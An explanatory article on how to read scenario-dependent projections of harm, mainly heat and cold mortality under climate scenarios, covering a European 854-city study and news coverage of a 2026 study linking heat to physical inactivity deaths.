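# Communicating Long-Range Projections of Harm That Depend on a Scenario

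## What is a conditional projection of harm, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A conditional projection of harm is an estimate of how much harm people would suffer at a future date if the world followed a stated course. A typical one, with a made-up number, reads: "Heat will cause 100,000 additional deaths a year by 2050 under a high-emissions scenario." Climate researchers have been making such estimates the longest, and their work supplies most of the evidence on how to build, report and check them. Estimates of harm from artificial intelligence decades ahead also depend on a course of events that may not happen.

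The meaning of the example depends on five things. The scenario is the "high-emissions" world named at the end. The harm is death from heat, so the count excludes hospital stays, lost working hours and flood deaths. The date is 2050. The example gives no range. The word "additional" implies a comparison world, which is the part readers most easily overlook. The deaths could be additional to those in a past period, which climate researchers call a baseline period. Or they could be additional to those that would occur in 2050 with the same larger and older population but without the warming. An ageing country would lose more people to heat in 2050 even if its climate stayed the same, so some deaths would be counted as due to warming in a comparison with the past but not in a comparison within 2050.

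The World Health Organization (WHO) published a figure of this kind in 2014. *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change*, edited by Hales, Kovats and colleagues (2014), states that climate change "is expected to cause" about 250,000 additional deaths in each year from 2030 to 2050. Childhood undernutrition accounts for 95,000 of them, malaria for 60,000, diarrhoea for 48,000 and heat among elderly people for 38,000. (These add up to 241,000, so the headline number is rounded.) The harm is limited to deaths from these four causes, with heat counted only among elderly people and undernutrition only among children. The date is a span of two decades. The scenario is only partly specified, because the assessment assumes continued economic growth and progress in health, but the headline sentence names no path for emissions. That sentence also doesn't give a range or identify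 the comparison world.

### Scenario, projection and forecast

A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of how the future might develop, which researchers assume rather than predict. A *projection* is an estimate of what would happen if a given scenario came about. A *forecast* is an estimate of what will happen that accounts for how likely each scenario is.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines these terms in nearly the same way. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of its sixth assessment, describes projections as depending on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". It defines "climate forecast" more narrowly than the definition above, as an estimate of the climate's actual course from a particular starting state, for instance over a season, a year or a decade. The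 wider definition is more useful for discussing harm in 2050.

Strictly, projections should use "would" and forecasts "will", but hardly anyone follows this rule. The made-up sentence about heat, for example, uses "will". WHO's "is expected to" is also the language of a forecast, and Scientific American's *Premature Deaths Multiply as Climate Changes* reports that WHO "predicts" the same figure.

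A *baseline scenario* is the reference for comparing other scenarios, often a world without new policy. It is different from a baseline period. The IPCC (2014) described baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" that show the emissions to expect without further policy effort, and it warned against treating them as predictions. "Business as usual" is a looser label for the same thing. The IPCC used it to mean that no policies are added to the current ones and social trends continue much as before. Some readers take it to mean "what will most likely happen", but the two meanings differ once new policy becomes likely.

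*Plausible* is a weaker word than "likely". Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the newest standard climate scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. CMIP7 is the seventh round of a project in which modelling groups around the world run the same scenarios through their models. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it has a non-negligible likelihood of occurring, and they say this is a subjective judgment. They designed their High scenario to have emissions "as high as plausible", and they expect people to consider it less likely than the middle scenarios. They don't assign probabilities to any of the seven scenarios, a choice that other researchers dispute.

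### What the RCP and SSP labels mean

Many studies of climate harm use older scenarios with codes such as RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and the number is the approximate extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP4.5 levels off at about 4.5 watts per square metre. RCP8.5 exceeds 8.5 by 2100, and researchers still disagree about whether it was too high for the ways they used it. Each pathway is called "representative" because it is only one of many that would lead to the same heating.

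By design, the RCPs contain no account of how society develops. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) supply one. The five families, SSP1 to SSP5, differ in their assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and cooperation between countries. SSP1 is a world of "sustainability", SSP3 one of "regional rivalry" and SSP5 one of "fossil-fuelled development". A combined label gives the family and then the heating, so SSP3-7.0 means regional rivalry with heating of 7.0 watts per square metre in 2100.

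The last number in a code such as SSP3-7.0 is easy to mistake for a temperature. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through one simple climate model for the news site Carbon Brief, and SSP3-7.0 led to about 3.7°C of warming by 2100 (*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, 2026). The 2026 scenarios replace the codes with plain names for their emissions levels, such as High, Medium and Very Low. They also drop the old baselines, which assumed no climate policy. Medium assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025, and its designers warn against treating it as the most likely future.

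### From a projection to a forecast

Anyone willing to put a probability on each scenario can turn a set of projections into a forecast:

P(harm) = sum over scenarios of P(harm | scenario) × P(scenario)

The vertical bar means "given". The sum weights the chance of the harm in each scenario by the chance of that scenario. For the sum to work, the scenarios must not overlap and must together cover everything that could happen. Published sets of scenarios do not meet that requirement as they stand. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the future may fall outside their range. Seven emissions curves also leave gaps, so a forecaster has to treat each curve as representing a band of similar futures.

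Take an invented country with two possible futures. Every number in the table is invented.

| | High emissions | Low emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the scenario occurs | 10% | 90% |
| Additional heat deaths a year in 2050, central estimate | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 60,000–160,000 | 10,000–35,000 |
| Chance of more than 60,000 deaths a year | 95% | 1% |

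Suppose the harm is "more than 60,000 additional deaths a year". Its overall chance is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.104, or about 10%. A newspaper that prints "a 95% chance of more than 60,000 deaths a year under high emissions" is correct, but if it omits "under high emissions", it overstates the chance about ninefold. If we treat the central estimates as averages, the expected number of deaths is 100,000 × 0.10 + 20,000 × 0.90 = 28,000 a year, a little over a quarter of the figure for high emissions.

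If the chance of high emissions rises to one half, the overall chance of the harm rises to 48%, but the projection of 100,000 deaths stays the same. Two people can therefore agree on every projection and still disagree widely about what will happen. Evidence that high emissions have become less likely lowers the forecast, but it isn't evidence against the projection of 100,000 deaths. The projection is still useful when the forecast is low, because a health ministry would want to know about a 10% chance of more than 60,000 deaths a year.

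### Four sources of uncertainty

The top row of the table shows the uncertainty about which scenario will occur. Climate models cannot resolve this uncertainty because it depends on politics, technology, population and growth. Each column has three other sources of uncertainty.

One source of uncertainty is *how the system responds*, since the same emissions may warm the planet more or less. Hausfather used 841 versions of his model, calibrated to the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity and to the warming so far. For the High scenario, the median warming in 2100 was 3.3°C, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. The width of such a range depends partly on what the modellers allow to vary. In earlier rounds, every model received the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the results left out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans will absorb. Van Vuuren and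 colleagues now ask modellers to start from emissions and calculate the concentrations where their models can do so, and they expect that this may widen the range.

A projection also depends on *how harm follows from exposure*. Researchers describe this with an exposure-response function, a curve that gives the change in risk at each level of exposure, such as the change in the risk of death at each daily temperature. Two teams that fit their curves to different cities or decades can estimate different death tolls for the same hot summer.

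*How people adapt* is the hardest of the four to place. Air conditioning, heat warnings and better housing lower the number of deaths at a given temperature. A modeller may include them in the scenario, treat them as a separate assumption, or leave them out. WHO's assumption of continued progress in health is partly an assumption about adaptation, because a country that is already reducing malaria loses fewer people when its climate becomes better suited to mosquitoes. For the High scenario of 2026, according to Hausfather, the modelling teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 worlds produced similar emissions, and they chose SSP3 because adapting would be harder in its divided world. Two worlds with similar emissions can therefore have different death tolls, and an emissions label alone does not show which one a projection describes.

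The standard scenarios leave out the damage that climate change would do to the society producing the emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume no such damage because other researchers will add it afterwards, and they acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the high scenarios, where the impacts would be largest. A country that lost much of its income to warming would probably not follow the scenario's emissions path.

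### Ranges within a scenario and ranges across scenarios

In the invented example, 60,000 to 160,000 is a range *within* a scenario. A hospital planner can use it to see how bad things could get if emissions turn out high. The central estimates run from 20,000 to 100,000, which is a range *across* scenarios. A government can use it to see how much difference the emissions path makes. Neither range is a forecast of deaths in 2050, because neither accounts for how likely each scenario is.

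In the example, 60,000 deaths is a poor best guess. It is at the bottom of the range for high emissions and far above the range for low emissions, and the overall chance of exceeding it is only about 10%. But readers who are told "between 20,000 and 100,000 deaths, depending on the scenario" may well settle on it because it is the midpoint.

The ranges of the real scenarios overlap. Hausfather's central estimates of warming by 2100 run from 1.6°C in the Very Low scenario to 3.3°C in the High one, a difference of 1.7°C. The range within the High scenario alone is 1.8°C wide, so knowing that emissions would follow the High path would still leave about as much uncertainty about the temperature as the whole spread of central estimates. The Medium scenario's range, 2.2 to 3.9°C, includes the High scenario's central estimate. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, the consortium of modellers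 who build such scenarios, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high-end scenario. These ranges cover only uncertainty about temperature, not about deaths or adaptation.

Readers also need to know which percentiles a range covers. Van Vuuren and colleagues plot their temperature results from the 33rd to the 67th percentile, while Hausfather reports the 5th to the 95th. Both used the same simple model, FaIR, so the narrower range does not reflect better knowledge.

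### When a projection lapses and when it fails

Suppose a householder calculates that the house will burn 1,000 litres of heating oil if this winter is as cold as the last one. If the winter turns out mild and the house burns 600 litres, the estimate has not failed, because it applied only to a winter as cold as the last. If the winter is just as cold and the house burns 1,500 litres, the estimate was wrong, and the householder should look for an error in the calculation or a heat leak in the house.

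A *lapse condition* is an observation, named in advance, that would show that the scenario no longer describes the world. For the householder, it could be an average temperature more than two degrees above last winter's. A *failure condition* is also named in advance, but it would show that the projection was wrong even though its scenario held. An example is burning more than 1,200 litres in an equally cold winter. A matching number is not enough to vindicate an estimate. If the house burns the projected 1,000 litres in a mild winter, the householder still has to explain why it did not burn less.

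William Briggs (2014), a statistician and critic of climate models, objected to the distinction in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, a conference paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that a bad forecast points to a flawed model, and that calling the forecast a projection afterwards doesn't change this. He is right about the householder who burnt 1,500 litres in a cold winter, but wrong about the mild winter, where the model of the house may have been good. His objection is strongest when nobody wrote down the conditions beforehand, because a modeller can then blame the scenario for any miss.

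Climate scenarios at both the low and high ends have become outdated. SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the older set, had global emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which Hausfather notes did not happen. At the high end, Van Vuuren and colleagues judge the emissions of SSP5-8.5 to have become implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their judgment concerns where emissions can still go by 2100, so it is more open to dispute than the missed decline from 2020, which anyone can check against the emissions record. Neither development tests the deaths or losses that researchers projected under these scenarios.

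## How does an emissions scenario become a number of deaths?

Researchers estimate deaths from an emissions scenario with a chain of models, each using the previous one's results as input. Emissions determine the concentrations of greenhouse gases, concentrations determine how much the planet warms, and the warmer climate determines the temperature in each city on each day. Researchers then use an exposure-response function to find the risk of death at that temperature, and combine that risk with population figures to calculate the number of deaths.

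*Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change, demographic and adaptation* (Masselot, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) does this calculation for 854 European cities and the years 2015 to 2099. These are all the urban areas with more than 50,000 inhabitants in the European Union, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and about 40% of those countries' people live in them. *Projecting climate change impacts on health* (Quijal-Zamorano, Masselot and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for researchers, goes through nearly the same steps for heat deaths in London.

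### From emissions to a city's daily temperature

Modellers use the scenario's yearly emissions to calculate how much of each gas stays in the air. They feed these concentrations into general circulation models, which simulate the atmosphere and oceans on a global grid. Masselot and colleagues used 19 of these models for each scenario. The models came from the round before the 2026 scenarios, so the results leave out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb.

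A global grid is too coarse for a single city, so researchers use results that NASA has refined to cells a quarter of a degree wide. For London, Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues average the cells that overlap the city and weight each one by the share of its area inside the boundary.

Climate models also have systematic errors. A model might make every July in London two degrees too warm. Because the risk of death rises steeply on hot days, that error alone would add heat deaths that warming did not cause. To correct such errors, researchers compare each model's simulation of past years with recorded temperatures. They adjust cold, mild and hot days separately and keep the model's long-term warming trend. Masselot and colleagues used 2000 to 2014 for this comparison. This gave them a temperature for every city on every day until the end of 2099. The temperature for 14 July 2071, for example,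 belongs to one day in a simulated climate and is not a forecast for that date.

### From a hot day to a number of deaths

To estimate an exposure-response function, researchers compare a city's past daily deaths with its temperatures. Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues used London's records from 1990 to 2012 and added up the effect over 21 days, since people may die some time after the heat or cold. The function is usually a U-shaped or J-shaped curve. The fewest people die at the *minimum mortality temperature*, where the curve is lowest. The *relative risk* (RR) at any other temperature is the risk of death there divided by the risk at the minimum, so an RR of 1.25 means a 25% higher risk.

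The *attributable fraction* is the share of a day's deaths that the temperature accounts for:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 100 people die in a city on a hot day with an RR of 1.25. The attributable fraction is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20, so the heat accounts for 20 of the deaths. Without the heat, 80 people would have died, and 25% more than 80 is 100. Taking 25% of 100 would give 25 deaths, which is too many because the 100 already include the people whom the heat killed.

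Measured risks are often smaller. *City-level impact of extreme temperatures and mortality in Latin America* gives an RR of 1.057 for days at the 95th percentile of a city's temperatures, which makes the attributable fraction about 5.4%. The risk was higher during the London heatwave of July 2022, when heat accounted for 370 of 1,773 deaths over twelve days, according to *Estimated mortality attributable to the urban heat island during the record-breaking 2022*. That is 21% of deaths, or an average RR of about 1.26. The 370 is a modelled estimate, and no one can identify which of the 1,773 deaths were caused by heat.

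Late in the century, many cities would have days hotter than any in the records used to estimate their curves. Masselot and colleagues extend each curve by assuming that every further degree multiplies the risk by the same factor. No one can test this assumption against a city's own records, and it matters most in the hottest scenarios.

### Population, age and the comparison world

The number of deaths due to temperature on a given day is the attributable fraction times that day's total deaths. The total depends on how many people live in the city and how old they are, so Masselot and colleagues used separate curves for five age groups, from 20–44 to 85 and over. Population and death rates come from the chosen SSP. These projections exist only for whole countries, so the researchers scaled them to each city using the ratio between city and country in 2010–2014. Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues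 show how such scaling can go wrong in London, where deaths among older people fell during the years they used for scaling while the national series stayed roughly flat.

Masselot and colleagues also spread the deaths of each five-year period evenly over its days. But more people die in winter, and Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues warn that ignoring the seasons may overestimate heat deaths. By the same reasoning, it would underestimate cold deaths, and both errors would make warming look more harmful on balance. The overestimate of heat deaths may be modest. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe from 2000*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026) applied the same cities' curves to past summers, and their results were broadly the same when they used summer death rates for the countries that had them.

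The last step is to separate the effect of warming from everything else. Masselot and colleagues calculated each scenario twice with the same future population, once with the projected temperatures and once with the temperatures of 2000–2014. The difference between the two results is the effect of climate change. In the invented city, the hot day might have had an RR of 1.10 in the older climate, and heat would have accounted for 9 deaths instead of 20, so warming is responsible for 11. On a winter day, warming might lower the RR from 1.10 to 1.05 and prevent about 4 deaths out of 100. The *net effect* over the two days is about 7 additional deaths.

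About ten Europeans now die from cold for every one who dies from heat, but the net effect of warming on deaths depends on how much each number changes. In most cities, the risk of death climbs faster as hot days get hotter than as cold days get colder, so the same rise in temperature adds more risk in summer than it removes in winter.

Masselot and colleagues' choice of comparison world also removes the effect of ageing. Drexel University's *Heat-Related Deaths in Latin America Projected to Double by 2050* attributes most of the doubling to older populations. The choice leaves out any deaths from earlier warming too. According to Barnes and colleagues, human activity had already made the average summer in these cities more than 1°C hotter by 2002.

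### What the 854-city study found

Masselot and colleagues ran the calculation for three scenarios. In SSP1-2.6, Europe acts on both emissions and adaptation, and global warming barely exceeds 1.5°C. SSP2-4.5 has slow progress on both and warming that probably stays below 3°C. SSP3-7.0 has regional conflict, little effort on either, and warming that probably ends up close to 4°C or above it. (Whether SSP3-7.0 is a plausible future is disputed.)

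The table shows the net effect of warming if people do not adapt to heat. A *person-year* is one person living for one year, so a rate of 45.4 per 100,000 person-years means about 45 extra deaths a year in a city of 100,000 people. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | SSP1-2.6 | SSP2-4.5 | SSP3-7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net deaths per 100,000 person-years | Peak of 7.6 in 2060 (−14.5 to 25.8) | Between 8 and 10 from 2070 | 45.4 in 2095–2099 (0.7 to 106.0) |
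| Net deaths a year at the end of the century | 7,826 (−24,627 to 40,142) | 17,856 (−16,885 to 60,303) | 80,010 (1,312 to 186,821) |
| Total net deaths, 2015–2099 | 616,798 (−790,865 to 2,411,446) | 636,034 (−957,325 to 2,354,502) | 2,345,410 (327,603 to 4,775,853) |

The additional 45.4 deaths per 100,000 person-years are a 49.9% increase over the 91 that heat and cold caused in the past. That figure covers only temperature-related deaths, and the percentage increase in deaths from all causes would be much smaller.

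The net rate varies widely around the European average. At the end of the century under SSP3-7.0, it is 124.0 in southern Europe (27.9 to 220.3) and 268.6 in Malta, the worst-affected country. In northern Europe it is −4.9 (−34.8 to 38.3), or slightly fewer deaths than without the warming. Ireland has the lowest rate, −18.0, though its interval runs from −65.7 to 72.5.

A table with one column per scenario shows how much depends on the path the world takes, but each column changes more than emissions. SSP1 and SSP3 also differ in population, age structure and death rates, and the same extra heat kills more people where more of them are old or in poor health. Masselot and colleagues note that the total would be at least two-thirds lower under SSP1-2.6 or SSP2-4.5 than under SSP3-7.0. They present this as a benefit of cutting emissions, but some of the difference may come from the populations.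 To isolate the effect of emissions, one would have to combine the temperatures of one scenario with the population of another.

### What it means when an interval includes zero

Under SSP1-2.6, the peak rate is 7.6, with an interval from −14.5 to 25.8. A negative number means warming prevents more deaths from cold than it adds from heat. Because the interval includes zero, the calculation does not show whether warming increases or reduces deaths overall.

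Masselot and colleagues combined each of the 19 climate models with 500 versions of the exposure-response curves, drawn at random from within the curves' statistical uncertainty. The interval covers the middle 95% of the 9,500 results. If the results followed a bell curve around 7.6 with about this width, roughly a quarter of them would show a net decrease. This doesn't mean that warming has no effect, and an increase would still be more likely than a decrease. But Masselot and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is "clear evidence" of an increase even in the mildest scenario.

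The direction of change is much clearer for heat deaths and cold deaths separately than for the total. Under SSP3-7.0 in 2050–2054, warming adds 36.7 heat deaths per 100,000 person-years (15.4 to 75.0) and removes 25.0 cold deaths (11.4 to 47.3), and neither interval includes zero. The net effect is an increase of 11.7 deaths, but its interval, −6.6 to 35.5, includes zero. A health service can therefore be fairly confident that it will treat more heat victims in that scenario, even though nobody can be confident that temperature-related deaths will rise overall. By 2095–2099, the interval for the net effect only just excludes zero, with a lower end of 0.7.

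All these intervals are ranges within a single scenario. They cover uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds and how deadly each temperature is, but not about which scenario will occur, how the population will change or how well people will adapt.

### What adaptation changes

Masselot and colleagues treat adaptation as a cut in the risk from heat, by 10%, 50% or 90%, and apply the same cut in every city. The formula is:

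RR after adaptation = 1 + φ × (RR − 1)

They describe φ as the rate of attenuation, but the formula works only if φ is the share of the excess risk that remains, which is 0.1 for a 90% cut. On the hot day with an RR of 1.25, a 50% cut in the excess risk lowers the RR to 1.125 and the attributable fraction from 20% to about 11%.

A 50% cut in excess risk prevents a smaller proportion of heat deaths on very hot days. If the RR is 3, heat accounts for 67% of deaths. Halving the excess risk lowers the RR to 2, and heat still accounts for 50%. This helps to explain the study's results for SSP3-7.0, where the net rate at the end of the century is 17.8 (−12.9 to 63.2) with a 50% cut and 45.4 without it. The cut does not affect cold deaths, so the heat part must have fallen from 84.3 to about 56.7, a drop of about a third rather than a half.

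A 10% cut in risk makes little difference in any scenario. With a 50% cut, SSP1-2.6 and SSP2-4.5 show a net decrease in deaths, especially after mid-century. SSP3-7.0 still shows an increase, and Masselot and colleagues stress that only a cut of close to 90% would reverse it. But the 50% cut reduces its total for 2015–2099 by almost nine-tenths, from about 2.3 million to 268,100 (−1,099,852 to 1,788,228). Readers told only that halving the risk is "insufficient" would probably not realize that the reduction is this large.

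A 50% cut in the risk from heat has precedents in some countries, though not across a whole continent. Masselot and colleagues cite estimates that the risk fell by 30% to 60% in Spain over recent decades, and by more in Sweden and Switzerland. Other researchers found little or no decline in the United Kingdom, Greece and Czechia. Grist's *Europe's hottest summer ever was also its deadliest* (2026) reports research by Kai Chen of Yale showing that air conditioning can cut heat deaths in the United States by more than half. Critics object to fixed percentages like this because people adapt in response to the heat they experience.

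The adaptation assumption can also contradict the scenario. In SSP1, Europe takes substantial action to adapt, yet the peak rate of 7.6 is calculated as if nobody becomes less vulnerable to heat. The assumption fits SSP3-7.0 much better, because Europe makes little effort to adapt in that scenario.

### Results by warming level

Researchers can report deaths at a warming level, such as 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures, instead of in a year such as 2050 or 2100. Masselot and colleagues found the year in which each climate model passes that level and averaged the results over about twenty years around it. Under SSP3-7.0 without adaptation, the net rate is 3.5 at 1.5°C (−8.6 to 22.7), 17.2 at 3°C (−6.2 to 53.4) and 41.7 at 4°C (9.6 to 81.4).

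The interval at 4°C is about a third narrower than the one for 2095–2099, although the central estimates are close. In the 2090s, fast-warming models are much hotter than slow-warming ones, which widens the range of projected deaths. At a given warming level, all the models have the same global temperature by definition, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly about regional climates and how people respond to heat and cold.

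Breitner-Busch, Masselot and colleagues (2025), in *An Estimation of Future Heat- and Cold-Associated Mortality in the Largest 15*, report results for the 15 largest German cities as the change in deaths per 100,000 people a year (see table).

| | 1.5°C | 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Cold deaths | −5.7 (−17.5 to 1.5) | −22.5 (−38.5 to −10.6) |
| Heat deaths | 6.0 (−2.7 to 23.3) | 31.1 (5.9 to 74.2) |
| Net effect | 0.3 (−12.2 to 15.6) | 8.6 (−15.8 to 46.5) |

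At 1.5°C the two effects almost cancel out. At 3°C both are several times larger, and the heat effect is larger than the cold effect in the central estimate. Hamburg's net rate is still slightly below zero at 3°C, while Munich's is 13.7. Breitner-Busch and colleagues write that the changes "will lead to" a net increase, but every interval they give for a net effect includes zero.

They also report results by date. For 2095–2099 under SSP3-7.0, the net rate in the same 15 cities is 34.0 (−8.2 to 96.4), four times the rate at 3°C. Both rates come from the same calculation, but they differ because warming under SSP3-7.0 passes 3°C well before the end of the century and continues. By the end of the century, the cities would have had about 80,000 additional deaths, which Breitner-Busch and colleagues estimate is an increase of roughly 1%.

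Warming levels are helpful when people disagree about emissions. Someone who thinks SSP3-7.0 is far too pessimistic may still want to know what 3°C would do, and 3°C is well within Hausfather's range for the Medium scenario of 2026. But results for a warming level still depend on the scenario. The German figures use the SSP3 population at the time when each model passes 3°C, and they assume no adaptation. In a scenario that warms more slowly, the world would reach 3°C later, when the population would be different and people would have had more time to prepare. The figures also use different baselines for warming and deaths. The 3°C is measured from before industrialisation, while the deaths are counted relative to the climate of 2000–2014.

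A reader can conclude something like "if the world reaches 3°C of warming, and German cities by then resemble those of SSP3 and have not adapted, heat would probably cause slightly more deaths than milder winters prevent". They cannot work out from the number when this would happen or how likely it is.

### When only the climate changes

Researchers can drop more of the scenario's assumptions by keeping society as it is today and changing only the climate. A 2026 study in *npj Clean Air* did this for six regions. According to UA.News' *At 2.75°C warming, heat-related mortality could rise in all regions*, the researchers took the hot conditions of 2018–2019, when the world was about 1.1°C warmer than before industrialisation, and simulated them at 2°C and 2.75°C of warming. They did not change population, death rates, vulnerability, the capacity to adapt, human emissions of pollutants or atmospheric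 circulation.

At 2.75°C, the increase in deaths from heatwaves ranged from about 37% in Europe to more than 95% in South America. Asia (45%) and North America (59%) were towards the lower end, and Australia (67%) and Africa (82%) were higher. The regions had very different starting points, so a larger percentage increase does not necessarily mean more deaths. Europe had the smallest percentage increase, but it started from 148.5 heatwave deaths per million people, so a 37% rise adds about 55 deaths per million.

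The study estimates how many more of today's people would die in heatwaves if the climate were warmer and nothing else changed. It isn't a forecast of deaths in any future year, as UA.News also points out. The real number could be higher because of an ageing population or lower because of adaptation. Unlike the net estimate for the 854 cities, the study's figure doesn't subtract the cold deaths that warming would prevent.

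The researchers also calculated deaths from air pollution. *How the global health burden changes due to heatwaves and air pollution* (Shen, Hegglin and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, combines the two kinds of death and finds that cleaner air would partly offset the effect of heatwaves. But UA.News reports that the published study advises readers not to add or subtract the estimates, because the researchers estimated deaths from heat, ozone and fine particles separately. The death of one person on a hot and polluted day could appear in more than one estimate.

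The same approach works for a single event. *Increasing risk of mass human heat mortality if historical weather patterns recur* estimates how many excess deaths there would be if the weather of August 2003, when a severe heatwave hit Europe, recurred in a warmer climate. It projects 17,800 in one week at 1.5°C of warming and 32,000 at 3°C. A hospital planner can use these numbers as a stress test, but not to estimate how often such a week would occur.

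Barnes and colleagues apply the idea to the past, where researchers know the temperatures and do not need an emissions scenario. They estimate that heat killed 430,365 people in the 854 cities during the summers of 2000 to 2025, and that 233,626 of them (184,565 to 274,584) would not have died without human-caused warming. Relative to the estimate, that interval is much narrower than any in the table of future deaths, partly because Barnes and colleagues count only heat deaths and do not have to subtract one uncertain number from another. They warn that their intervals leave out several sources of error, including errors in the population data and in the structure of the climate models.

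Grist reports a modelled total of more than 50,000 heat deaths in the same cities in the summer of 2026, about two-thirds of them due to human-caused warming. This total is not comparable with the 80,010 deaths a year projected for the end of the century under SSP3-7.0, so it does not show that Europe is already most of the way to that level. The 2026 figure counts all heat deaths in one exceptionally hot summer, including those that would have occurred without human-caused warming. The 80,010 is a multi-year average of the additional deaths relative to the climate of 2000–2014, after subtracting the lives saved by milder winters.

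## What happens to the conditions when a projection reaches the news?

In March 2026, news outlets around the world reported that heat could cause hundreds of thousands of extra deaths by 2050 because people would exercise less. Their source was one paper in The Lancet Global Health, *Effects of climate change on physical inactivity* (García-Witulski, Rabassa and colleagues, 2026). Few readers of the news would have learned that the paper gives one number for each of three scenarios.

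### From a hot month to a number of deaths

WHO counts adults as physically inactive if they get less than 150 minutes of moderate or 75 minutes of vigorous exercise a week. García-Witulski and colleagues used WHO's yearly estimates of the share of adults who were inactive in 156 countries from 2000 to 2022. For each country and year, they counted the months whose average temperature fell into each of five bands, from below 4.2°C to above 27.8°C. They then compared inactivity in each country's warmer and cooler years, because comparing Brazil with Norway would mix the effect of heat with their other differences.

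Each additional month above 27.8°C, in place of one below 4.2°C, was associated with a rise in inactivity of 1.44 percentage points (95% interval 0.49 to 2.39). Hardly any reader would guess that the comparison is with such a cold month. Warming in a tropical country turns warm months into hot ones, so the relevant figure there is the difference between the estimates for the warm and hot bands.

The researchers calculated how many months would move into a hotter band between 1995–2014 and 2040–2059, so "by 2050" means an average over two decades. They converted the extra inactivity into deaths using published estimates of how much more likely inactive people are to die. Using the same method, they estimated that inactivity now causes 6.52 million deaths a year. The deaths in the table would be in addition to these.

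| | SSP1-2.6 (low emissions) | SSP2-4.5 (intermediate) | SSP5-8.5 (high emissions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in inactivity, percentage points (95% interval) | 0.98 (0.47–1.49) | 1.22 (0.58–1.85) | 1.75 (0.84–2.66) |
| Additional deaths a year | 469,000 | 521,000 | 699,000 |
| Lost productivity a year, international dollars | 2.40 billion | 2.59 billion | 3.68 billion |

The published figure of 0.47 to 0.70 million deaths is a range across scenarios. It runs from the central estimate for low emissions to the central estimate for high emissions, and the paper gives no statistical interval for deaths in any scenario. (The 0.47 in the top row is a coincidence, because it refers to percentage points of inactivity.)

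If we assume that deaths rise in proportion to inactivity, we get rough intervals of about 220,000 to 710,000 deaths a year under SSP1-2.6 and 340,000 to 1,060,000 under SSP5-8.5. The low-emissions interval alone is about twice as wide as the published range. These intervals cover only the uncertainty about how heat affects activity. They leave out the uncertainty about how many deaths inactivity causes. They also leave out disagreement between climate models, because the researchers used the average of all the models. The researchers write that they did this "to incorporate uncertainty", but averaging removes the differences that a range would show.

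As in the 854-city study, the columns also differ in population. The rise in inactivity is 79% larger under SSP5-8.5 than under SSP1-2.6, but the number of deaths is only 49% larger.

### Limitations and outside comments

García-Witulski and colleagues list several weaknesses. People reported their own activity in questionnaires, which they may have misremembered or exaggerated. The data are yearly national averages, so they can't show differences between seasons, regions or age groups, or between sport, commuting and physical work. The researchers kept the distribution of people within each country as it was in 2010. They studied only temperature, leaving out floods, cyclones and other hazards that could keep people indoors.

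Another weakness, which may be more serious, is that at least six in seven of the data points have no survey of their own. WHO's estimates draw on 507 surveys, while the analysis has 3,588 combinations of country and year. WHO fills the gaps with a statistical model, which may smooth away the small year-to-year changes that the analysis depends on or create patterns of its own.

The outside experts whom journalists quoted mostly discussed the topic's importance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study estimates that extreme heat-related physical inactivity could cause more than* (2026), the climate physicist Anna Cabré welcomed the attention to an indirect effect of heat and put the increase in deaths at close to 10%. Aurora Monge, who lectures in architecture at the University of Navarra, noticed that Spain's result is the same in all three scenarios. She gave it as 8%, but the paper's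 figure is 8 deaths per 100,000 people. Results for the United States and India are also the same in all three scenarios, probably because the method counts whole months, so more warming adds no deaths unless it pushes another month into a hotter band. Jonathan Patz, a health researcher quoted in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Inactivity in a warming world could spur hundreds of thousands of deaths*, said that anything that compromises regular exercise will bring broad public health risks. In these comments, none of the three discussed how uncertain the number of deaths is.

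### What the news reports kept

Most reports correctly described the deaths as annual. They differed much more in how they treated the scenarios.

The Greek newspaper Τα Νέα kept the condition in the same sentence as the numbers, reporting that there could be 470,000 to 700,000 additional deaths a year "depending on the emissions scenarios" (*Η αύξηση της θερμοκρασίας ενδέχεται να προκαλέσει 700.000 επιπλέον θανάτους ετησίως*, 2026, in translation). But the headline gives only the 700,000. Samantaroy (2026), in *Rising Temperatures Could Drive Millions to Physical Inactivity, Unequal Burden in LMICs*, also tied the range to the scenario, said there were three scenarios, and reported most of the limitations.

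Good Morning America's *Hotter temperatures may push millions toward a more sedentary lifestyle* (2026) gives the range of 470,000 to 700,000 near the top without stating any condition. García-Witulski explains only in the last paragraph that the lower figure assumes low emissions and the higher figure assumes high emissions. The story also includes a projection of up to 70 deaths per 100,000 people in Somalia, without stating that this is the high-emissions result. The low-emissions result is about 45.

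Two Indian outlets reported less about the scenarios. NDTV's *Physical Inactivity Due To Heat May Cause Up To 700,000 Deaths Annually* doesn't mention them, and National Herald's *Climate change could drive millions globally into physical inactivity by 2050* mentions them only for India's death rate, which doesn't change between scenarios.

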